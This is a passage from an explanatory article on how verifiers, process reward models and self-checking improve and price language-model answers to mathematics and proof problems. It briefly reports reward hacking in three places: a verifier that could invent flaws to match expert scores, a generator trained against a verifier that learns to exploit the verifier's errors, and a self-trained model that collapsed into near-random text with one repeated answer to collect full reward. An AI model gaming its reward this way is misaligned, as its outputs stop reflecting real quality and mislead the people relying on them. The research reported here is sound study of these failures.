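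Math-Shepherd's automatic labels also produced a better verifier for these Llama models than PRM800K's human labels did. But there were four times as many automatic labels, and they came from solutions similar to those the verifier would later judge, while GPT-4 had written the solutions in PRM800K. The result therefore doesn't show that automatic labels are more accurate than human ones. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a refinement that uses tree search to choose which endings to explore, and calls it the most effective of the automatic methods.

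This method needs a known answer to grade endings against, so it doesn't work for proofs. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean instead. A model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version passes. Lean then checks the steps in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the rest as incorrect. A second model uses the error message to classify the failure as an error in the mathematics or only in the formal syntax.

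About 17,800 theorem statements yielded 10,634 usable proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. At two model calls per statement, this took roughly one call for every four labels, whereas Math-Shepherd needed eight completions for each label. The first call for each statement is long, though, because the model writes a whole proof in two languages.

These labels are noisy too, mostly because sound steps can fail in Lean. When another model audited 47 proofs labelled incorrect, it found no error in 20. The researchers removed the categories of failure that caused most of the mislabelling, but in the two largest remaining categories the auditing model judged 26 of 60 flagged steps to be sound. Verifiers trained on the data still improved substantially.

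### The arithmetic of checking each step

The examples so far use step scores only to choose among finished solutions, but the scores can also guide generation. The generator proposes a next step, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. If the step is rejected, the generator tries again from the same point. A common variant draws several candidates for each step and keeps the one with the highest score.

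Suppose an answer has ten steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. A whole attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^10, so a correct answer takes 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 generated steps. With a perfect step checker, each step takes two tries on average, so the whole answer takes 20 generated steps. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove the general version for an answer of D steps, which takes D × 2^D generated steps with whole attempts and 2D with a perfect step checker.

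Small errors in the checker add up over many steps. Suppose half of proposed steps are right, and the checker accepts every right step and 5% of wrong ones. An accepted step is then right with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.025), or 95.2%. A ten-step answer has every step right with probability 0.952^10, or about 61%, and a 100-step answer with probability below 1%. To keep 90% of answers correct, the checker could accept about 1% of wrong steps in a ten-step answer, but only about 0.1% in a 100-step answer.

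The flawed step checker is still far better than a whole-answer verifier with the same error rate. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and the solve rate is 1 in 1,024, accepted wrong answers outnumber accepted right ones by at least 51 to 1, so precision is at most about 2%. Checking each step keeps the solve rate at every check close to one half, where a 5% error rate lowers precision much less.

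The two kinds of check also work well together. If a reliable final test can reject the 39% of finished answers that are wrong, the system restarts only 0.6 times on average and writes about 31 steps for each correct answer, instead of 10,240. Adding a trained step verifier in this way would suit a program that has a good final test but no reliable way to judge half-finished code.

These figures depend on what counts as a correct step. In the analysis by Botta and colleagues, a perfect checker accepts a partial answer exactly when some continuation would make it valid. This is a stronger condition than being free of errors, since a partial answer can contain only true steps and still have no valid continuation. Math-Shepherd's labels, which depend on whether a solution can still be finished, are closer to this definition than PRM800K's.

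A perfect checker of this kind can be as hard to build as a solver. In Subset Sum, a program that could tell whether a partial selection can still reach the target could solve the whole problem by deciding whether to include each number in turn. So if P and NP differ, no fast program can do this in every case. Botta and colleagues similarly prove that generating a valid answer can be NP-hard even when checking a finished one is easy. A trained step verifier approximates the perfect check of partial answers, with the aim of getting most of its benefit.

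### Going back after a mistake

A step-by-step search that can only move forwards cannot recover from accepting a wrong step. It may retry the next step indefinitely, because no correct continuation exists. The obvious remedy is to let the search erase some of what the generator has written.

Botta and colleagues tested a trained verifier on strings of nested brackets, where a program can tell exactly whether a string is valid. They trained a small language model on such strings and collected beginnings that led it to make errors. From these beginnings, it produced a valid string only 33% of the time. They then added a verifier that could trigger up to four erasures, and accuracy rose to 76% when each erasure removed four symbols and to 92% when it removed six. Training the verifier took very little compute because it had about a thousand parameters, used the language model's internal representations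 as input, and learned from 792 examples.

The gains were smaller on new beginnings that had not been selected for causing errors. Out of 10,000 completions, errors fell from 240 to 179 when the generator already avoided unlikely symbols, and from 462 to 200 when it did not. In a more realistic task, writing test cases for short Python functions, the share of requested cases that were correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. A verifier that gave random scores reached 66.3%, so erasing text at random accounts for almost none of the rise. But the baseline varied considerably across the five runs, and the improvement is only slightly larger than its standard error.

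Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study verifiers that give a number instead of a yes or no. The ideal number, called the value, is the average final reward the generator would get by continuing from the partial answer. Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate the same quantity. If the values are exact, the system can choose each step with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the value. The finished answers then have exactly the same distribution as the generator's own answers after all the bad ones are discarded.

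With slightly wrong values, forward-only sampling can drift far from that distribution. In one of their examples, the generator picks the letters "a", "b" and "c" at random, and any string without a "c" is valid. If the verifier overrates strings that end in "a" by 10%, the system picks "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The excess is too small to notice in a string of ten letters, but in a string of 10,000 it is nearly five standard deviations. Every string is still valid, but the outputs are less varied and balanced, which matters when a user wants a fair sample of the good answers.

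In another example, the verifier's score arrives one step late. It can't help choose the current step, but it shows whether the previous step was good, so a system that can go back can still use it.

Their algorithm, VGB, moves randomly through the tree of partial answers. At each point it can add a step or erase the last one. The probability of adding a step depends on the generator and the verifier's value for the longer answer, while the probability of erasing one depends on the verifier's value for the current answer. If the verifier's values are all within a constant factor of the truth and the final reward is exact, the distribution of finished answers can get arbitrarily close to the correct one, and errors no longer build up as answers get longer.

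The number of moves grows roughly as the cube of the answer's length, or as the square with a modification. A forward-only search needs fewer, but sampling whole answers can take a number of attempts that grows exponentially with length. For 100 steps with even odds at each, the cube is a million, while 2^100 is about 10^30. The guarantee weakens if the verifier is accurate only on average, which is more realistic for a trained model. In experiments by Rohatgi and colleagues, VGB produced better-balanced samples than forward-only sampling on several tasks, though it mostly used more compute. On Python test cases, it gave a more accurate spread of lengths but hardly changed the share of distinct outputs.

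### Verifiers that grade full proofs

The step verifiers of 2023 read a solution once and gave each step a score. Many newer ones write out their reasoning first, which takes more compute. *PRO-Step* (2026) traces this approach to GenPRM, a 2025 model that explains its judgement of a step before labelling it, and so points to the error as well as detecting it. The verifiers trained on LeanPRM work the same way.

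DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, applied the idea to complete proofs. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had experts score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with small gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists the flaws it finds in a proof and gives the proof a score. The verifier's reward was one minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

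Under that reward, a verifier could still do well by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. When they added its judgement to the reward, the average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate as before.

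The researchers then used the verifier's scores as the reward for training a proof generator. As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training data. Experts were slow to label proofs, so the researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any flaw it reported. A proof got a 1 if no flaw was confirmed, and otherwise got the lowest score that enough of the reports supported. This relies on Christiano's point that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labels entirely.

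For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of the reports from its checks and wrote 512 revised proofs. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

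Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks is a strict test. If each check has a 90% chance of missing a particular flaw, and the checks err independently, the flawed proof passes all 64 only about once in 850 tries. But the rule also rejects about 47% of correct proofs that would each pass a single check 99% of the time. Repeating the check doesn't help with flaws the verifier can never detect.

Several later systems divide the work in a similar way. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists Aletheia in its survey of earlier work. Aletheia is an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, with separate parts for generating, verifying and revising, and it moved from competition problems to research mathematics. The survey also notes that Huang and Yang reached gold-medal level in 2025 with publicly available models in a loop of checking and revising, so that result did not require a specially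 trained verifier.

Training a specialised verifier can take fairly little expert time. Kong and colleagues trained one for undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs with about 2,000 expert annotations. Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, which could have taught the verifier to reject nearly everything, so the researchers added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' advice. The verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. On proofs held out from training, it agreed with experts substantially better than GPT-5.5 did.

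The same study measured how general-purpose models with no special training judge 888 proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, accepted 79% of valid proofs and 27% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% and 62%. On a problem with a solve rate of one in ten, those rates would give precision ceilings of 25% and 15%. The researchers deliberately chose proofs that were hard to judge, so the ceilings would probably be higher on ordinary ones.

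### New subjects and stronger generators

A verifier learns from the mistakes of particular generators on particular problems, and its accuracy may drop with other generators or problems. The evidence on how much it drops is mixed.

Lightman and colleagues tested their verifiers on 234 questions from recent school examinations and competitions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Their process model chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting. The test was only a modest change of subject, and it used the same generator and problems of similar difficulty.

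*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step. Newer evidence comes from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on different data for the same number of updates. Each run was fairly small, with about 256,000 written verdicts. The table's columns use different measures of accuracy, so figures are comparable only within a column.

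| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

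Training a verifier on PRM800K's human labels helped most on ProcessBench, but on the olympiad proofs in IMO-GradingBench it raised accuracy only to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. This verifier also did little better than random at choosing among candidate proofs. The verifier trained on Lean labels chose better proofs as the number of candidates grew, but it gained almost nothing on ProcessBench, where a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Training a model to solve problems did not improve its checking. A large general-purpose model beat every small specialist in this comparison, but cost much more per check.

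Stronger generators cause a related problem. The Math-Shepherd team found that a small verifier choosing among a large generator's solutions did worse than majority voting, while a large verifier helped a small generator considerably. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier beat the reverse pairing. The two results are compatible because Cobbe and colleagues compared which model to enlarge, and a strong generator can give better answers overall even if the verifier adds nothing.

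An experiment with a single generator shows the effect more directly. Before reinforcement learning, the Math-Shepherd verifier raised a Mistral model's accuracy on MATH-500 to 37.3%, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. The researchers then trained the generator with the verifier's scores as its reward, after which majority voting reached 42.3% and the verifier only 41.1%. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such training can also teach the generator to exploit systematic errors in the verifier's scores without reasoning any better. DeepSeek addressed this by retraining the verifier in every round, which adds compute each time.

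Outside mathematics, step verifiers need a new definition of a good step as well as new data. *VersaPRM* covers several subjects with synthetic training data, and *BioPRM* (2026) checks biology laboratory protocols step by step and cites similar models for science and medicine. In *PRO-Step*, a model answers questions using retrieved documents, so the verifier must judge whether each step follows logically and whether the documents support it.

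Single steps are harder still to label for agents that act in software or on the web. Whether opening a particular file was useful may become clear only much later, whereas a line of algebra is right or wrong when the model writes it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that developers then have to estimate an action's quality from how the task eventually turns out. Like Math-Shepherd's, these outcome-based labels are noisy because of luck and recovery, and getting each outcome may require running an entire task.

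## Language models that check their own or each other's answers

A language model can judge its own answers or those of another model. Self-checking can help because a model may detect a mistake in a finished answer that it did not avoid while writing. How much it helps depends on the model, the task and how the user asks for the verdict.

### What a model gains from checking its own work

Song and colleagues gave the accuracy version of the generation–verification gap a formal definition. Let J(G) be the average score of the answers from a generator G, which is simply its accuracy if right answers score one and wrong ones zero. A verifier V gives every candidate a weight. The reweighted generator, G_V, produces each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times its weight. The gap is

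gap(G, V) = J(G_V) − J(G).

Rejection sampling gives accepted answers a weight of one and rejected answers a weight of zero. For a single problem, the gap is then the precision ceiling minus the solve rate, or tp/s − p.

A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however good the verifier. The relative gap corrects for this by dividing the gain on each problem by the largest possible gain, 1 − J(G), and averaging over problems. In the running example, the solve rate is 0.1 and the gap is 57 points, so the relative gap is 63%. With the same verifier and a solve rate of 0.9, the gap falls to 9 points but the relative gap rises to 94%.

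Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each mathematics problem from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had each model check its own answers once. They used base models so that the further training that turns a model into an assistant would not affect the results. In one format, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote a justification and then a mark from 1 to 10 or a yes-or-no verdict. They also ran knockout tournaments between pairs of answers.

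The smallest models, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2, could solve some of the problems but gained nothing in nearly every format. Among larger models that gave written marks, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend and was often small. In one test, each of three formats raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and requiring an answer to pass all three raised it by 3.65.

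Even on 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, where checking is easy, only the largest models benefited from checking their own grids. Qwen-2 72B improved from 9% to 26% correct, while smaller models in the same family gained almost nothing.

A developer can also fine-tune a model on the answers it accepted and repeat the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Coverage rose for small numbers of samples but fell for large ones, which means the answers became less varied. Song and colleagues suggest that the model loses rare correct answers because it fails to recognise them.

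Self-training can last longer with a different signal, but it can also collapse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model whenever its answer matched the majority of its own 32 attempts. On two of three training sets, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. The model ended up writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question, since perfect agreement earns the full reward. Testing the model on a small set of labelled problems is enough to show when to stop training.

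### Verdicts with written reasoning

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer the question "Is the answer correct?" An answer's score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" as its next word. In the fuller version, the model first writes out a step-by-step check.

Training this version requires examples of good written checks. To produce them, the researchers gave a model a correct solution to consult, which made errors easier to find, and kept the checks whose verdicts were correct. The trained verifier works without a reference solution.

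One of their test problems shows how writing out the reasoning helps. Two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for taking both. A proposed solution overlooked "each" and calculated $8 for the pair instead of $16. A scoring-only verifier gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The generative verifier recalculated the price of the bundle, found the mismatch and gave 0.0015. A generative verifier can use the result of each written step in the next, while a scoring-only verifier has to do all its work in one pass over the text.

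Written checks contain mistakes too, so Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 of them per candidate and averaged the scores. Using this verifier to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%, a larger gain than a scoring-only verifier produced. But at the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, 32 checks of 2,000 tokens each would cost $3.20 for a candidate that cost 8.4 cents to write. A fair comparison therefore has to give the alternatives the same budget.

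Training a model to solve problems does not necessarily teach it to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used known answers to train small Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions. They then tested how well the models judged another model's solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after learning to solve and 62.3% after learning to check. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training gave almost the same result, 68.8% and 69.5%, so the difference may not persist in larger models.

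Training a model to check answers also made it better at solving problems. Across six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained only to check solved 38.4% of problems, compared with 38.9% for the one trained to solve. The model trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens.

### Checking another model's answers

The models that Song and colleagues tested are old, and none had the reasoning training that is now standard. Self-checking seems to be less useful for newer models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models checked their own answers, answers from the same model family and answers from other families. Checking across families gave the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest families in the study, self-checking gained almost nothing.

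Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while they answer, which leaves few errors for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is weak evidence, though, because Chen and colleagues cite analyses in which such apparent checks had little effect on the final answer.

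Shared mistakes are another possible explanation. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's answers resembled their own. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly fewer from other families. Reasoning training strengthened this pattern in the two Qwen families where Lu and colleagues could compare models before and after it.

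Part of the cross-family advantage may simply reflect differences in solver strength. A strong model that checks its own answers is checking a strong solver, which has little room to improve. Many of the solvers in other families are weaker, so there are more mistakes to catch and they are easier to spot.

Verifier gain, the measure that Lu and colleagues use, can also overstate the benefit. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy, with the answers to all problems pooled. For example, a verifier might accept every answer to easy problems, where the solve rate is 0.9, and a random tenth of the answers to an equal number of hard problems, where it is 0.1. About 83% of the accepted answers would be correct, compared with 50% of all answers, but sampling until the verifier accepts an answer would still solve only half the problems. Verifier gain nevertheless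 predicted the actual improvement across 144 solver–verifier pairs, and more closely with ten attempts than with three.

A small experiment with newer models illustrates how hard it is to tell whether a second reviewer helps because it is a different model or because it is a better one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026; not the Song of *Mind the Gap*) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus 4.6 in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two Opus 4.6 reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than the same-model review.

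Self-checking can still help if the model can use something it lacked while answering. *VeriHarness* (2026), which concerns agents on long tasks, gives several examples. A verifier can compare separate attempts to find disagreements, and look up a source or redo a calculation for a single disputed claim. With a checklist drawn from past failures, it can also catch a requirement that every attempt missed.

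### When a stronger verifier adds little

As with unit tests, a stronger generator's errors are more likely to get past the verifier. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this with 15 models, each used as both generator and verifier. They compared generators only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so that differences in difficulty would not distort the results. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

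The false acceptance rate f rose from 0.32 for the weaker generator to 0.83 for the stronger one. Even if the verifier accepted every correct answer, its acceptance would raise the odds that an answer is correct about threefold for the weaker generator and only 1.2-fold for the stronger one.

Wrong answers from weak models often contradict themselves, which may make them easier to detect. When a strong model overlooks a case early on, it tends to reason consistently from there, so the later steps look sound.

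Problem difficulty mainly affected how often verifiers accepted correct answers. Verifiers often work out their own solution and compare it with the candidate. On a hard problem, that solution is more likely to be wrong, so they reject more correct answers.

Paying for a better verifier brings little benefit in several situations. GPT-4o had only a small advantage over Qwen2.5-7B on easy problems, where both recognised most right answers, and on very hard ones, where both judged poorly. Its advantage was also small with strong generators, because both verifiers missed many of the errors. The smaller model saves money in these cases, but neither verifier improves the results much. GPT-4o was most worth its price on medium-difficulty problems and with weak to medium-strength generators.

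A smaller generator can also come close to a larger one when both use the same verifier. On mathematics problems that the models solved 70 to 80% of the time on average, Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B fell from 10.3 points to 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered their answers.

### Ten thousand checks per question

If a single check is unreliable, a user can run many. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, write 200 answers to each question and check every answer 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and a proof, then looked for errors. They selected the answer that passed the most checks. If the leading answers had nearly equal scores but differed, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

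The table gives the number of questions solved. The last column is for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote of 200 | 200 answers, self-checked | o1-preview, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 428 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 131 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 95 |

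These are single runs, and AIME has only 15 questions. On one of those questions, checking could identify a correct answer that voting would miss. The correct answer, 601, appeared once in 200 attempts, while 124 attempts gave the answer 1. The correct attempt passed 98% of its checks, and no attempt ending in 1 passed more than 36%.

On MATH, self-checking needed the pairwise comparisons to beat majority voting, and it solved 457 problems without them. Models often overlook an error when they read one answer alone. They find it more easily when they know where to look, and a disagreement between two answers shows them where.

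Zhao and colleagues found that a verifier chose a correct answer more often as the pool of candidates grew, even though it had more wrong answers to reject. They counted only questions with at least one right answer in the pool and kept the number of checks per answer fixed. Their explanation is that some correct answers are better argued than others, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a rigorous one that passes nearly every check.

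In this case, the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. With reward models the wrong answer often scores higher, so a larger pool does not help with every verifier. It also did not help with every kind of question. On the olympiad part of LiveBench, self-checking solved 10 of 44 problems and majority voting solved 11, which the researchers attribute to the unusual format of the questions.

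The procedure produces about 130 million tokens per AIME question, which cost around $650 at the time. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks would lower that to $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier would lower it to $12. With Flash as the verifier, the system still solved 7 of the 15 AIME questions, but on MATH it solved 456 problems, slightly fewer than majority voting.

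### Working out which verifiers to trust

A user can also combine many different verifiers. Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, uses 33 open reward models and language-model judges. The verifiers vary widely in accuracy, so a plain average gives the inaccurate ones too much influence. A user could learn better weights from labelled answers, but would need a lot of them.

Weaver instead estimates the weights mainly from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers err independently, they agree more often than chance only because both can partly tell right answers from wrong ones. Let a_i be the share of all candidates that verifier i accepts, and a_ij the share that verifiers i and j both accept. The equations behind Weaver then imply

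a_ij − a_i a_j = p(1 − p)(t_i − f_i)(t_j − f_j).

A user can measure the left side without any labels and estimate p from a handful of labelled questions. Three verifiers give three equations for the three unknown values of t − f. For example, if p is 0.5 and the left side is 0.12 for verifiers 1 and 2, 0.10 for 1 and 3, and 0.075 for 2 and 3, then t − f is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for verifiers 1, 2 and 3. Each verifier's acceptance rate then gives t and f separately. Weaver fits all the pairs together, drops verifiers that seem unreliable, and combines the remaining verdicts into a probability that the answer is right.

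Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks, when given 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. Majority voting scored 72.2%, and coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 100, was 91.9%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 86.7% with a single attempt.

Weaver's main weakness is its assumption that judges make independent errors. Judges often accept the same wrong answers, and Weaver's equations count that agreement as evidence that the judges are accurate. The results on graduate-level science also look fragile. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on the Diamond subset of GPQA, far above the 43% that Iyengar got on GPQA with a combined score from the same project. Some of the difference may come from a version of Weaver that groups questions by their true share of correct answers, which an ordinary user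 would not know.

Running all the verifiers took roughly 34 times as much computing as generating the answers. The researchers therefore trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score directly from a question and an answer, a technique called distillation. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and added 0.57% to the computing needed to generate answers. Total computing per question fell by about 97%, and the 99.97% reduction reported in the paper's abstract appears to cover verification alone. The small model was trained on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested on the other 20%, so using it on a new subject would probably require running the full set of verifiers again to produce training data.

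### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

A verifier can redo a calculation, but it can check a fact from memory only if it has already learned that fact. Qwen-2 72B correctly answered 41% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and Song and colleagues found that self-checking raised this by less than one percentage point. Lu and colleagues likewise found smaller gains on factual knowledge than on mathematics and logic puzzles.

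Even so, a model can sometimes recognise a fact that it cannot recall. Davidson and colleagues invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to judge whether a statement of the fact was true before they could state it themselves. With further training, the gap closed in most of them. Training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not reveal when the gap opened or closed.

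When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the gap reopened, because the models' ability to produce the old answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them. When the models were instead trained on a changed version of a fact, they gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and the old one as correct, since no training sentence had marked the old one as wrong. A filter built on such a model would let outdated answers through.

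Commercial models show the same stages for real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts, could recognise but not recall others, and could do both for recent, widely reported ones. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

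At those rates, filtering the model's own answers would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87% if its wrong guesses were as easy to reject as the altered scores in the test. They are probably harder to reject, because the model already rates them as plausible. This may also explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gain on facts, since all their candidates came from the model that checked them. Longer reasoning did not close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

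## What an accepted answer costs and how to divide a budget

A verifier can make answers more accurate and still not be worth its cost. Whether it is worth paying for depends on what a right answer is worth, how much harm a wrong one does, and what else the money could buy, such as more candidates or attempts at another problem.

### Drawing until something passes

Suppose a system draws a candidate, checks it, and repeats until the verifier accepts one. Each round costs c_g + c_v whatever the verdict, and ends the search with probability s, the verifier's acceptance rate. The search therefore takes 1/s rounds on average, and an accepted answer costs

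(c_g + c_v)/s.

With a free and perfect check, this reduces to c_g/p, the cost-of-pass of Erol and colleagues.

In the running example, a candidate costs 8.4 cents and a written check costs 10 cents. The verifier accepts 13.5% of candidates, so an accepted answer costs $1.36 on average, but about one search in ten takes 17 or more rounds and costs over $3.

An error-free verifier at the same price would bring the cost to $1.84. The flawed verifier looks cheaper only because it often ends the search with a wrong answer. Its cost per correct answer is (c_g + c_v)/(tp), or $2.04, but this figure is also a poor guide because it doesn't depend on f. By this measure, a useless verifier that accepted everything would cost $1.84, the same as a perfect one, so a sensible comparison must also include the cost of wrong answers.

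### When checking pays

Let B be the value of a correct answer and L the loss from a wrong one. Using one unchecked sample is worth, on average,

pB − (1 − p)L − c_g,

and drawing until the verifier accepts is worth

(tp/s)B − (1 − tp/s)L − (c_g + c_v)/s.

Subtracting one from the other shows that checking pays when

B + L > (c_v + (1 − s)c_g) / (p(1 − p)(t − f)),

provided that t is greater than f. Only the sum of B and L matters, because replacing a wrong answer with a right one gains B and avoids L.

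Suppose generating a candidate and checking it each cost 1, the solve rate is 0.9, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates (t = 0.9) and 5% of incorrect ones (f = 0.05). An accepted answer then costs 2.45 on average and is correct 99.4% of the time.

| Value of a correct answer | Loss from a wrong one | Net value, one unchecked sample | Net value, drawing until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
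| 100 | 0 | 89 | 96.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 100 | −2 | 6.9 |

Checking is worthwhile here once B + L exceeds 15.5. If an answer is worth 10 (B = 10), the check isn't worthwhile when a mistake does no harm (L = 0), but it is when a mistake loses 100 (L = 100).

The threshold is lowest for problems of medium difficulty. It is about 7 at a solve rate of 0.5, 24 at 0.1 and 130 at 0.99. It is higher at 0.99 because almost no answers need correcting, and at 0.1 because the search is long and still often ends with a wrong answer.

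On hard problems it may be best not to use the model at all. The search is worth more than nothing only if

tpB > f(1 − p)L + c_g + c_v.

With B = 10 and L = 100, the search breaks even at a solve rate of exactly 0.5 and loses money on average below that. Cheaper computing helps only a little, because even if candidates and checks were free, the search would still lose money at solve rates below 0.36. Lowering that threshold further would require a more accurate verifier.

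At the prices in the running example, the 10-cent judge is worth its cost when B + L is above $1.51 at a solve rate of 0.9, or $2.26 at 0.1. B + L is well above these thresholds for most professional work, but may not be for sorting millions of database records. The threshold is much higher for a poor judge. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, B + L has to exceed about $24 at a solve rate of 0.9.

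*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to choosing a model by putting a dollar price on each error. On difficult MATH questions, reasoning models were more economical once a mistake cost more than 20 cents, if the user didn't mind waiting. A mistake that takes a worker six minutes to correct costs 20 cents even at a wage of $2 an hour.

### What a check costs at current prices

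The cost of a check depends heavily on which model does it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) prices GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* lists $2 and $10 for the smaller Sol, and Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models* lists $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI sells for high-volume work. The table gives the price of a check that reads a 500-token problem and a 2,000-token answer, then writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The cost ratio r compares that price with the 8.4-cent price of a candidate from Astra.

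| Model that checks | Price of one check | Cost ratio r |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 cents | 1.19 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.5 cents | 0.30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.125 cents | 0.015 |

OpenAI also charges less for input that its servers have recently processed and stored, at $0.40 per million tokens for Astra. The discount hardly affects a short mathematics problem, where output makes up most of the cost, but it matters more for an agent working on a large codebase. Reading 100,000 tokens of code costs 80 cents the first time and 4 cents after that, so further attempts and checks on the same code can be much cheaper than the first.

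Luna's checks cost an eightieth as much as Astra's, but a small model will probably make more mistakes. A user can combine the two by using Luna to select which candidates Astra checks.

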